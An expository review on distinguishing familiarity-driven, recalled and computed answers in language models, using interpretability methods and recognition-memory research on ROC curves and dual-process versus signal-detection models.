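# Telling familiarity-driven answers from computed ones inside language models

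## What are familiarity-driven, recalled and computed answers?

In the psychology of memory, familiarity is a graded sense of having met something before, without retrieving any detail about it. The usual example comes from Mandler's *Recognizing* (1980). A passenger on a bus sees a man and feels sure of having seen him before, but cannot say who he is. The passenger wonders whether he is someone from work, an actor or the milkman, and may eventually realize that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial certainty is familiarity. Identifying the man takes retrieval, and psychologists now use the word recollection for the retrieval of specific details of an earlier event. Mandler thought it unusual for the two to be so clearly separated in daily life, and expected them to work together in most acts of recognition. Tunney, Mullett and colleagues (2012), in *Does the butcher-on-the-bus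 phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, call the story a rhetorical device, but it does illustrate how a person can be certain of having met someone without recalling anything else about him.

Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, can give a confident answer with little basis. A question's wording may resemble a lot of training text, and the model then replies fluently whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. Such an answer is familiarity-driven. Other answers are recalled from a stored fact or computed, but all three kinds look alike to the reader.

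### Three routes to an answer

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) starts from the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model correctly completes with "Sweden". The model may give this answer because the name sounds Swedish and people with Swedish-sounding names are mostly born in Sweden. It would then need no information about Lindgren, the children's author. In a familiarity-driven answer like this, the question or a name in it is familiar, but the model has neither recalled nor computed the specific fact. The model may instead produce the same word by retrieving an association, learned in training, between Lindgren and her country of birth. That is a recalled answer.

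Different parts of a question or prompt can be familiar. One is the form of a name, as when a model gives South Korea as the citizenship of an unknown "Kye Ji-Su". Another is the phrasing, since a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" merely because the city often follows those words in training text. A third is a famous name, in a question about that person that the model cannot answer. Only the famous name closely resembles the case of Mandler's passenger, who has met the man before, because a shortcut from the sound of a name needs no earlier meeting. Evidence about one of these cases does not automatically apply to the others.

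A computed answer is one that the model derives from the contents of the question through intermediate results. For example, a model could find 17 × 24 by multiplying 17 by 20 to get 340, multiplying 17 by 4 to get 68, and adding the two to get 408. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists this kind of method, which uses partial products, alongside others such as rounding and correcting (17 × 25 = 425, then 425 − 17 = 408). A model can also compute an answer without following a procedure taught in school. For example, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents causal evidence that separate groups of units inside language models produce the different digits of a result.

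The type of question does not determine which route a model takes to an answer. If the product 17 × 24 appeared often enough in training, a model could recall 408. A geography question can also involve an intermediate result. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) had a model name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, and found that the model used the country to reach the answer without writing it. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat retrieval and reasoning as the ends of a continuum, and place a task along it by how much the model must transform information before it can answer. Most tasks need some of both, so the three routes are best treated as clear cases with many mixed cases between them.

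### Where the human analogy stops fitting

Psychologists' distinction between familiarity and recollection differs from the distinction between retrieval and computation in language model research. Recollection is itself a form of retrieval. *Varieties of recollective experience* (Kihlstrom, 2020) describes it as remembering an event as an event, with its time, its place and one's own part in it. Familiarity is neither retrieval nor computation. Any borrowing from memory research therefore needs three categories of answer: familiarity-driven, recalled and computed. A two-category scheme would group familiarity-driven answers with properly recalled ones, when the aim is to tell them apart.

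A recalled answer most resembles a person's plain knowledge of a fact, rather than recollection of the occasion when they learned it. Kihlstrom illustrates the difference with a multiple-choice test. A student may choose an option because she remembers the textbook page where it appeared, because she just knows it, or because it feels familiar and she infers that it is probably right. Amnesia provides some evidence that remembering and knowing are distinct. After a head injury, the patient K.C. could not recall a single event of his life, yet he still knew that he used to spend weekends and summers at a family cottage. Likewise, a model can store Lindgren's birthplace without any record of the text that supplied it. In Kihlstrom's four experiments, people who wrongly recognised a word often reported a feeling of familiarity and seldom reported knowing, though this finding depends on people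 classifying their own experiences correctly.

Kihlstrom's scheme doesn't include calculation, but an older line of experiments combined familiarity, recall and calculation in one task. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) repeatedly gave people problems such as 23 × 27 and asked them to decide quickly each time whether to retrieve the answer or work it out. People's decisions depended on how often they had seen the parts of the problem, rather than on whether they knew the answer. When the experimenters kept the numbers but switched the operator, turning a familiar multiplication into an unfamiliar addition, people were just as likely to think they knew the result.

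Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested whether people were instead glimpsing the old problem's answer and taking it for the new one. Their 25 participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving and calculating, then 1.4 seconds to begin a retrieved answer or 20 seconds to begin a calculated one. A correct retrieval earned ten times as many points. For some problems, the screen usually went blank straight after the choice, so people answered only two of every seven showings. These problems became familiar while their answers had little chance to, yet choices still followed familiarity with the problem. The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column from the AFT, an American teachers' union, describes people who believed they could answer a trivia question about golf scoring because they had recently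 seen some of its words in another task. So people have a quick familiarity signal that can arrive before retrieval and mislead them about what they will retrieve. Whether language models have anything like it has to be tested separately.

### The meanings of memorisation

Papers on language models often call an answer "memorised" when the model did not compute it, but they use the word in different senses. In the narrowest sense, the model reproduces training text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls this verbatim memorisation, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use "memorisation" on its own only for something close to it. A standard test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly.

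A second sense of memorisation concerns facts. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "factual memorisation" when a model has learned the content of a passage and can use it in other words. For example, a model that has met the structure of cats' eyes only in an encyclopaedia article can explain to a user why cats see well in the dark. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) also treats memorisation as factual recall when it contrasts memorisation with reasoning. Memorisation can also mean a failure to generalise, as it does in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026). A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, an example from Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), is a pure case because it has no answer for 13 × 12.

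Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events and found that the conditions that favour word-for-word reproduction need not be those that favour learning the facts. Structured lists of the facts, the tersest material they used, improved question answering least, and more varied documents improved it more. A recalled answer is memorised in the sense that the model has learned the fact, and "memorised" has that meaning from here on unless a named work uses it differently.

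### What the finished answer leaves open

The distinction matters because the three kinds of answer fail for different reasons, which suggest different checks. A familiarity-driven answer, such as a birthplace guessed from a name, is right when the person fits the pattern but wrong for an author with a Swedish name who was born in Chicago. A recalled answer fails when the stored association is false or out of date, and a computed one fails when a step is wrong. A recalled fact can be checked against another source and a calculation can be redone, while a familiarity-driven answer needs independent evidence that it had any basis.

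A reader who has only the answer cannot choose among these checks. Correctness is no guide, as "Sweden" shows, and confidence is not much better. Saynova and colleagues count an answer as confident if it keeps turning up when they rephrase the question, and their shortcut answers all meet that definition by design. Asking again in other words may therefore bring back the same shortcut. The model's own account of its reasoning is also weak evidence, because such accounts can misrepresent the process that produced the answer, as Wang and colleagues note from earlier work.

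Yetman illustrates the general difficulty with a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She arrives home with them, but she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in her town. Her arrival doesn't show which. More testing helps, since a driver who only turns right will fail once a road is closed, and a model can similarly be tested on unfamiliar questions. Such tests show how the model does in general but leave open how it produced any particular answer.

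### Layers, activations and the tools for reading them

A model learns these routes during training instead of having programmers write them in. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that developers cannot simply read off the strategies a model learns this way. They can, however, record every number the model calculates.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from that position and earlier ones to produce an updated list. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model used in much of this research, has 28 layers. The numbers at each layer and position are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and then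 stay fixed.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (English or French, say), and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula works on new inputs, the activations carry information correlated with the label, but that information may not be the property the researcher meant to measure. Yetman describes a study in which probes separated true statements from false ones well, but their accuracy collapsed, in some cases below chance, on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had apparently relied on a confound, a difference that correlated with truth in the training set.

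When a model computes an answer, a probe that seems to detect an intermediate result may instead be detecting the inputs given in the question. Merin took arithmetic word problems and changed one digit in each, keeping the rest of the wording the same. By comparing the variants, he could read the digit from the activations at the end of the prompt with an average accuracy of at least 79% in each of four models, where chance is 10%. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached 12% to 27% on the same problems, so a probe can fail even when the information is present. The activations at the end of the prompt also carried traces of irrelevant items in the question, such as a colour word.

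Unlike probing, which only reads a model's activations, steering changes them. The researcher adds or removes a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers, and checks whether the output changes. Yetman gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read from its activations which player held each square. When researchers added a direction that switched a square from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses this information rather than merely carrying it. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in more than one place.

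Both methods require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for properties without labels. It learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of candidate features, each with its own direction, under a penalty that lets only a few be active at once (hence "sparse"). Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and name it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answers mentioned the bridge where they otherwise would not have, and even described the model as the bridge.

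### ROC curves and AUROC

Most probes return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Suppose a probe should give recalled answers higher scores than familiarity-driven ones. Four recalled answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiarity-driven ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.75, two of the four recalled answers count as a yes, a hit rate of 50%, and none of the familiarity-driven ones do, a false-alarm rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 raises the hit rate to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 25%. At 0.35, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 50%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold falls.

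The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures how well a score separates the two sets of answers across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen recalled answer scores higher than a randomly chosen familiarity-driven one. In the example, the recalled answer scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.81. An uninformative score would get 0.5, and a perfect one 1.0. The AUROC doesn't show why a score separates the answers. If the recalled answers all came from longer questions, a probe that measured question length could do just as well.

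Memory researchers draw the same curve from people's confidence ratings. *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* (Broers and Busch, 2020) describes a version in which participants see old and new pictures and rate each from "sure new" to "sure old". The leftmost point counts only the "sure old" responses as a yes, the next point adds the "probably old" ones, and so on down the scale. The area under the curve again measures how well people tell old from new. Psychologists have also studied the curve's shape, on the theory that recollection should bend it differently from familiarity, because in the dual-process model recollection either happens or fails, while familiarity is graded.

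## How do ROC curves separate familiarity from recollection in people?

In a standard recognition experiment, people study a list of words and then rate a mix of those words and new ones from 1 ("sure it was new") to 6 ("sure it was old"). We can't tell from a single rating whether someone recollected studying the word or merely found it familiar. But recollecting a detail tends to make people certain, while familiarity can come with any degree of confidence. Fitting a mathematical model to the ROC curve from many ratings can therefore estimate how much each process contributes.

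### From ratings to points on a curve

Yonelinas (2001), in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, had 18 students read aloud lists of 58 words, each shown for 1.5 seconds. For half the words, the students also judged whether a number lay between two others, which divided their attention. Each test contained 25 words studied with full attention, 25 studied with divided attention and 25 new ones.

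The students gave a 6 to 49% of the words they had studied with full attention and to 2% of the new words, so the leftmost point of the curve has a hit rate of 0.49 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Counting the 5s as well raises the rates to 0.65 and 0.05. Adding the 4s, the 3s and the 2s in turn raises the hit rate to 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92, and the false-alarm rate to 0.13, 0.28 and 0.56. Adding the 1s would count every word as a yes and make both rates 1 whatever people remembered, so the six ratings give five useful points.

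### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which has influenced research on recognition since the early 1960s, treats familiarity as a quantity that varies from word to word. Even new words, which weren't on the studied list, have some familiarity from ordinary life. The theory assumes that familiarity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Studying a list makes its words, called old words, temporarily more familiar, which shifts their bell curve to the right. The distance between the averages of the old and new words, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). When d′ is 0, familiarity is useless for telling old words from new. When it is 1, the average old word is more familiar than about 84% of new words.

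The two bell curves overlap, so people need a cut-off, and they call a word old if its familiarity exceeds it. This cut-off is the criterion, c. If zero on the familiarity scale lies halfway between the two averages, new words average −d′/2 and old words average d′/2. The theory then gives:

false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

hits = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 1 and c = 0, people accept 31% of new words and 69% of old ones. If they become less willing to say "old" and c rises to 1, they accept 7% of new words and 31% of old ones. Their memory is just as good, since d′ is still 1. A six-point rating scale amounts to using five criteria at once, from very strict to very lax.

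The theory predicts that the z score for hits equals the z score for false alarms plus d′, where each z score is found by applying the inverse of Φ to the rate. When the z scores are plotted against each other, the points therefore fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. The line's intercept, its height where the false-alarm rate is 50%, equals d′. On an ordinary ROC plot, the points form a symmetrical bowed curve.

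ROC curves from recognition tests are usually lopsided, with more hits at the strict end than a symmetrical curve would have. A single familiarity signal with equal spread for old and new words can't produce this shape, however large d′ is. It would give a z-ROC slope of 1, whereas Yonelinas reports a typical range of 0.6 to 0.9, and the slope was 0.63 for words his participants studied with full attention.

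### Adding recollection to the equations

Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, proposed that recollection supplies the extra hits. In his dual-process model, people recollect something about a studied word with probability R, and they then accept it with high confidence. If recollection fails, which happens with probability 1 − R, they fall back on familiarity and accept the word only if it exceeds the criterion. A new word has no study event to recollect, so only familiarity can cause a false alarm:

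false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

hits = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′/2 − c)

The equations assume that the two processes are independent, so people are no more likely to recollect a word when it is highly familiar. They also apply the criterion to familiarity alone, so people who become stricter reject more of the merely familiar words but none of the words they recollect.

Suppose R = 0.3 and d′ = 1. A false-alarm rate of 0.05 requires a criterion of about 1.14. At that criterion, familiarity alone would lead people to accept 26% of old words. The full hit rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.26, or about 0.48. The same calculation for laxer criteria gives the other rows below.

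| False-alarm rate | Criterion c | Hit rate from familiarity alone | Hit rate with R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Recollection adds 22 percentage points to the hit rate in the first row, where the criterion is strict and people would have rejected most of the recollected words on familiarity alone. It adds only 5 in the last row, where the criterion is lax and they would have accepted most of those words anyway. As the false-alarm rate approaches zero, the hit rate approaches R, so the curve starts at 0.3 on the vertical axis instead of at the bottom left corner.

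The bend in the curve comes from d′. If d′ were 0, old and new words would be equally familiar, and the hit rate would be 0.3 plus 0.7 times the false-alarm rate. This plots as a straight line from 0.3 on the vertical axis to the top right corner. Raising d′ bows the line upwards. To estimate R and d′ from real ratings, a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted curve closest to all the observed points.

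In z scores, the false-alarm rates at the two ends of the example are −1.64 and 0, and the hit rates are −0.05 and 1.22. The slope between the end points is therefore about 0.77. The line curves slightly, with a slope of about 0.69 over the first stretch and 0.85 over the second. This curve could in principle distinguish the dual-process model from its main rival, in which a single graded signal varies more for studied words than for new ones, but Yonelinas warned that it is very hard to detect.

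*Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) argues that recollection can be partial, even though the model says it "either happens or fails". A person may recollect several details of studying a word or just one, and some details are more informative than others. The model only requires that retrieval sometimes falls below a threshold and gives no help in telling old words from new ones. It also allows very familiar words to get the top rating, 6, so the proportion of 6s is not a pure measure of recollection.

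### What list length and study time do to the curve

Before 1994, researchers faced a puzzle: better memory came with a lower slope in some experiments but not in others. Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund found in 1992 that longer study greatly improved recognition but left the slope near 0.8. In a 1968 experiment by Donaldson and Murdock, the slope fell from almost 1 to 0.3 as the gap between study and test shrank and performance improved.

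The dual-process model offers an explanation. Under the model, the slope should fall when recollection (R) improves largely on its own, and stay about the same when familiarity (d′) improves with it. Yonelinas calculated that if R rises from 0.33 to 0.67 while d′ stays at 0.42, the slope falls from 0.79 to 0.58 and the intercept rises from 0.80 to 1.28. If R rises from 0.33 to 0.50 and d′ rises from 0.42 to 0.94, the slope stays at about 0.79 and the intercept rises to 1.39.

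He tested this in three experiments in which people studied two lists of words and then rated their confidence that a test word came from a particular list. He also estimated recollection with Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, which doesn't use the shape of the curve. It compares how often people accept a word when asked about its own list with how often they accept it when asked about the other list. In the table, "familiarity" is the estimated probability that an old word was familiar enough to accept. The slopes and intercepts for the second experiment come from an ordinary old-or-new test.

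| Experiment | Condition | Recollection | Familiarity | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-word lists | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 30-word lists | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 6-word lists | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.88 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18-word lists | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 seconds of study | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 second of study | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

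In the first experiment, shortening the lists from 30 words to 10 raised recollection from 0.40 to 0.56 and hardly affected familiarity. As the model predicts, the intercept rose and the slope fell. People made more false alarms with the long lists (14%) than with the short ones (9%), which inflates the familiarity estimate for the long lists. After correcting for this, familiarity was 0.05 higher with short lists, much less than the 0.16 difference in recollection.

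Asking which list a word came from might have led people to recollect when they would normally have relied on familiarity. The second experiment therefore added a test in which people only had to say whether a word had appeared in either list. The two tests produced nearly identical curves, and list length had the same effects on both. People seem to use recollection when it is available, even if the task doesn't require it.

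The third experiment varied study time instead of list length. Sixteen undergraduates studied pairs of words for one or three seconds, then judged the words one at a time. Longer study increased both recollection and familiarity, and the slope barely changed. This matches the earlier finding by Ratcliff and colleagues, and explains how recollection can change while the slope stays steady.

The estimates of recollection and familiarity also predicted the curves fairly well. In the first experiment, the predicted slopes were 0.64 for short lists and 0.76 for long ones, and the observed slopes were 0.57 and 0.74. In the third, the predicted slope dropped slightly with longer study, from 0.86 to 0.81, but the observed slope did not drop. These tests are more demanding than fitting the model to the curves, because the estimates came from yes-or-no answers at a single criterion.

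Yonelinas then repeated the estimates at every level of confidence. Familiarity grew steadily as the criterion became more lenient, and the z-ROC slopes for familiarity alone were between 0.91 and 1.00. Recollection stayed roughly constant, except for dips at the extremes in the first two experiments, where some scores were close to 0 or 1 and distorted the calculation. The evidence on list length comes from those two experiments, which had only six participants each. Four people took part in both, and one participant in the first was Yonelinas himself.

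### Asking people whether they remember or know

Another way to separate the processes is to ask people which one they used. In the remember/know procedure, which the psychologist Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, people answer "remember" if they can retrieve something specific about studying the word, and "know" if they think they studied it but can't retrieve any details. The students in the 2001 experiment made this judgment after each confidence rating. They were told to answer "remember" only if they could tell the experimenter what they recollected, such as how the word had looked or what they had been thinking when they studied it.

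Researchers estimate recollection as the proportion of "remember" answers. The proportion of "know" answers underestimates familiarity, because people answer "remember" when a word is both familiar and recollected. Researchers therefore divide the "know" rate by the proportion of words that people did not recollect. This correction can reverse a conclusion. In the 2001 experiment, dividing people's attention raised the "know" rate from 0.38 to 0.45, but it also lowered the "remember" rate from 0.45 to 0.29, which left more words available for a "know" answer. After the correction, familiarity fell from about 0.69 to 0.63.

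These reports agreed well with the curves. Fitting the dual-process model to the confidence ratings gave recollection estimates of 0.49 with full attention and 0.31 with divided attention, close to the "remember" rates. Students also gave the top confidence rating to 94% of the words they said they remembered, which fits the model's assumptions. But the students made both judgments about the same words, so one could have influenced the other.

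To rule this out, Yonelinas tested another 54 students, 18 with each of three methods. All of them heard one list of words while rating how pleasant each word was, and another while counting syllables. Rating pleasantness makes people think about a word's meaning, which usually helps them remember it. The ROC method estimated recollection at 0.50 for the pleasantness list and 0.24 for the syllable list. The "remember" rates were 0.54 and 0.19, and the process dissociation estimates were 0.57 and 0.25. Three groups doing different tasks would probably not agree so closely if R were only a convenient number for describing a curve.

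But remember/know reports depend on people understanding the question. Under some conditions, people answer "remember" when they can't report any details. Yonelinas and colleagues think such misunderstandings have contributed to much of the dispute over whether the reports reflect two processes or just stronger and weaker memories. They recommend a training stage in which participants must justify their "remember" answers.

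### Speeded tests and brain damage

Familiarity usually becomes available sooner than recollection. *Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding* reports that familiarity usually starts 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, and recollection at 500 to 800 milliseconds. Forcing people to answer within about 700 milliseconds should therefore make them rely almost entirely on familiarity. Sorting ordinary answers by speed gives a similar order. In *Similar time course of fast familiarity and slow recollection processes*, which compares people with a macaque, the human familiarity estimate from ROC curves peaked among answers that took about 1,049 milliseconds on average, and the recollection estimate among answers that took about 1,209 milliseconds. These times include making the response as well as retrieving the memory, so they don't show when each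 process begins.

Brain damage can also impair one process more than the other. Much of this research concerns the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for remembering events. Patients with amnesia after damage there tend to produce curved but symmetrical ROCs, as familiarity alone should. Poor memory in general doesn't explain the symmetry. Yonelinas and colleagues report that healthy people's curves remained lopsided even when shorter study time lowered their performance to the patients' level.

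Familiarity does not always survive such damage. In *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Yonelinas (2025) recalls expecting amnesia to spare familiarity and being surprised that patients with extensive damage had deficits in both familiarity and recollection. Patients with milder damage after cardiac arrest had trouble only with recollection. Their pacemakers prevented brain scans that would have confirmed where the damage was, but later studies of patients with damage confined to the hippocampus found the same selective loss. *Medial thalamic stroke and its impact on familiarity and recollection* reports a similar pattern after damage to the thalamus, deeper in the brain. The ROC, process dissociation and remember/know methods all showed impaired recollection and no significant loss of familiarity.

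Damage that impairs familiarity more than recollection is much rarer. In *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, Argyropoulos, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2021) tested MH, a man with damage to the right perirhinal cortex, which is close to the hippocampus. They measured familiarity and recollection with ROC curves and by comparing answers given under deadlines of 800 and 2,400 milliseconds. Averaged over both methods, MH's familiarity was 1.91 standard deviations below that of healthy people, while his recollection was only 0.33 below. For seven patients with hippocampal damage, familiarity was 0.57 below and recollection was 0.73 below.

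The contrast between MH and the hippocampal patients is imperfect, because the hippocampal patients were significantly worse than healthy people at both recollection and familiarity, and differed significantly from MH only in familiarity. When Argyropoulos and colleagues included one more patient and related the size of each brain region to performance, poorer recollection was associated with a smaller hippocampus. Poorer familiarity was associated with a smaller parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region, and not with the perirhinal damage that had made MH seem informative. The case for two separable processes is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear which region supports familiarity.

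### Recent uses in working memory

Psychologists have since applied the model to memories that last only a second or two. Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024), in *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, asked people whether two sounds were the same or different. People detected a change of syllable, such as "beet" to "bait", more easily than a change in pitch or apparent location, and this advantage came from recollection alone. With brief tones masked by noise, the estimates showed a contribution from familiarity but none from recollection.

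Norris and Yonelinas (2026), in *Memory's double take*, showed people five coloured squares for one second and, after a half-second gap, five more. In one test, people looked for a change, and either one square changed shade or all stayed the same. In the other, they looked for a repetition, and either one colour was repeated or all were new. A person who has kept a square's colour in mind can be certain that it has changed or that it has not. The model therefore needs two recollection probabilities, one that raises the hit rate for repetitions and another that lowers the false-alarm rate for changes.

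When "same" is the yes answer, recollecting a repetition raises the left end of the curve, as in an ordinary word test, and recollecting a change pulls the right end away from the top right corner. Among 24 participants, the average z-ROC slope was 0.70 when they looked for a repetition and 1.55 when they looked for a change. The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on which kind of item people can recognise with certainty.

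In a second experiment, 28 people also reported whether they had perceived a specific change or repetition, or only sensed one. Recollection estimates from the "perceive" reports correlated with estimates from the curves at 0.61 in the change test and 0.75 in the repetition test. For familiarity, the two methods' estimates correlated at 0.78 and 0.79. "Perceive" reports did not correlate significantly with the curves' familiarity estimates, nor did "sense" reports with the curves' recollection estimates.

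In these experiments, however, Norris and Yonelinas use "recollection" to mean keeping a colour actively in mind over a short gap, whereas in the word-list experiments it means retrieving details of an event that has left the person's mind. The same equations fit both cases because they describe how a process that can fail outright combines with a graded signal. Researchers cannot identify that process from the shape of the curve, so they have to rely on the task, people's reports or other evidence.

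## Do ROC curves show that there are two processes?

Psychologists agree that ROC curves from recognition tests are lopsided but disagree about the cause. Pratte et al. (2010) confirmed that averaging the data does not create the asymmetry. Yonelinas attributes the extra hits at the strict end of the curve to recollection, but a model with a single graded memory signal can produce almost the same curve.

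### One signal with unequal spread

The unequal-variance model keeps the single scale of memory strength from signal detection theory, but it lets old words vary more than new ones. This is plausible, because studying a list probably adds more strength to some words than to others. Suppose new words have an average strength of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while old words have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The model then gives:

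z(hits) = μ/σ + z(false alarms)/σ

In z scores, this is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. In Ashby's (2024) example, a σ of 1.25 produces a slope of 0.8, about what researchers typically find.

The two models can produce similar ROC curves. At false-alarm rates of 0.05 and 0.50, the dual-process curve for R = 0.3 and d′ = 1 has the same hit rates as an unequal-variance curve with a slope of 0.77 and an intercept of 1.22 (a σ of about 1.30 and a μ of about 1.58). The curves stay close between those two points.

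| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, dual-process model | Hit rate, unequal-variance model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.20, the gap is 2.2 percentage points. A hit rate near 0.70 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), where n is the number of old words in the test. For the gap to be twice the standard error, n has to be about 1,700, even if we know the false-alarm rate exactly. Onyper, Zhang and Howard (2009), in *Some-or-none recollection*, tested each person on 384 old items, which is a lot for one experiment. With 384 items, the standard error is 2.3 points, slightly more than the gap.

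Combining the answers of five people would give enough trials, but people differ in how well they remember, and some words are easier to remember than others. Pratte and Rouder (2012), in *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, report that ignoring both differences made confidence intervals up to 80% too narrow.

The gap between the curves is larger at the strict end, about 8 points at a false-alarm rate of 0.01. But a person who sees 384 new words makes only about four false alarms at that rate. The unequal-variance curve reaches the other curve's hit rate of 0.36 at a false-alarm rate of 0.02, or about eight false alarms, so the choice between the models could depend on a difference of about four false alarms.

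When researchers have compared the models directly, the unequal-variance model has usually done better. Wixted (2007), in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, describes the literature as almost unanimous in favour of signal detection. Jang, Wixted and Huber, in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, compared how well each model accounted for both ordinary yes/no tests and tests in which people choose between an old word and a new one, and found that the unequal-variance model did best.

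Even the unequal spread may be unnecessary. Equal spread gives a symmetrical curve if memory strength follows a bell curve, but it may not. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* (Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues, 2026) uses a distribution with a longer tail on the weak side. Its shape is the same for old and new words, and studying a word only shifts the distribution. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate raised to a power, k, which gets smaller as memory improves. With k = 0.22, the hit rates at false-alarm rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 are 0.52, 0.70 and 0.86. These are within 0.04 of the dual-process curve, although the model has one memory parameter instead of two.

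### Wixted's case for graded recollection

Wixted argues that the unequal-variance model is compatible with two processes, although most researchers treat it as a single-process theory. Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, proposed that people base each decision on both recollection and familiarity. In this account, both signals are graded, and people add them before comparing the total with their criterion.

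The sum of two normally distributed signals is also normal, and if the signals are independent, their variances add. Only old words can be recollected, so only they get the additional variance, which gives exactly the unequal-variance model.

In the example above, old words have a variance of about 1.69. Familiarity could contribute a variance of 1 and an average strength of 1, and recollection a variance of 0.69 and an average of 0.58. But the curve would be identical if familiarity contributed an average of 0.5 and recollection 1.08. If Wixted is right, researchers can't tell from the curve how much each process contributed. The values of R and d′ they get from Yonelinas's equations would then describe the curve without measuring recollection and familiarity.

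Some evidence that recollection is graded comes from source memory, which is memory for how or where someone encountered an item, such as which of two voices read a word aloud. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* reports that people's accuracy about the source rose gradually with their confidence. If recollection either happened or failed, their most confident judgments would be accurate and the rest would be no better than chance. In 2010, Wixted and Mickes proposed a model of confidence ratings in which both recollection and familiarity are continuous.

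This view also weakens the support that remember/know reports give to the dual-process model. In *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012) note that a model with one dimension, memory strength, can explain almost all results from that procedure if people say "remember" for strong memories and "know" for weaker ones. Such a model would also predict that Yonelinas's students were highly confident about the words they said they remembered.

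Gradually rising accuracy doesn't refute Yonelinas and colleagues, though, since they accept that recollection can be partial. The disagreement is then about whether recollection fails completely for some studied words.

### Recollection that is graded but can fail

Onyper and colleagues think that some do. In their "some-or-none" model, recollection succeeds with probability R, as it does for Yonelinas, but a recollected item gets a variable boost in strength instead of automatic high confidence. If r is the average boost, the hit rate is:

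hits = RΦ(d′/2 + r − c) + (1 − R)Φ(d′/2 − c)

The false-alarm rate is the same as in the dual-process model. When r is very large, recollected items pass every criterion and the equation becomes Yonelinas's. When r is small, the two groups of old items overlap, and the curve looks like that of the unequal-variance model.

Onyper and colleagues had 220 students study either words or travel photographs and then rate test items on an eight-point scale. Among those who studied words, the unequal-variance model fitted better for 63 people and the dual-process model for 41. Among those who studied photographs, the dual-process model fitted better for 72 and the unequal-variance model for 44. In a second experiment, the unequal-variance model again did better for words, by 44 to 31, and the dual-process model for photographs, by 49 to 26. Earlier studies that favoured the unequal-variance model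 had used words almost exclusively, so their near-unanimity may partly reflect that choice of material.

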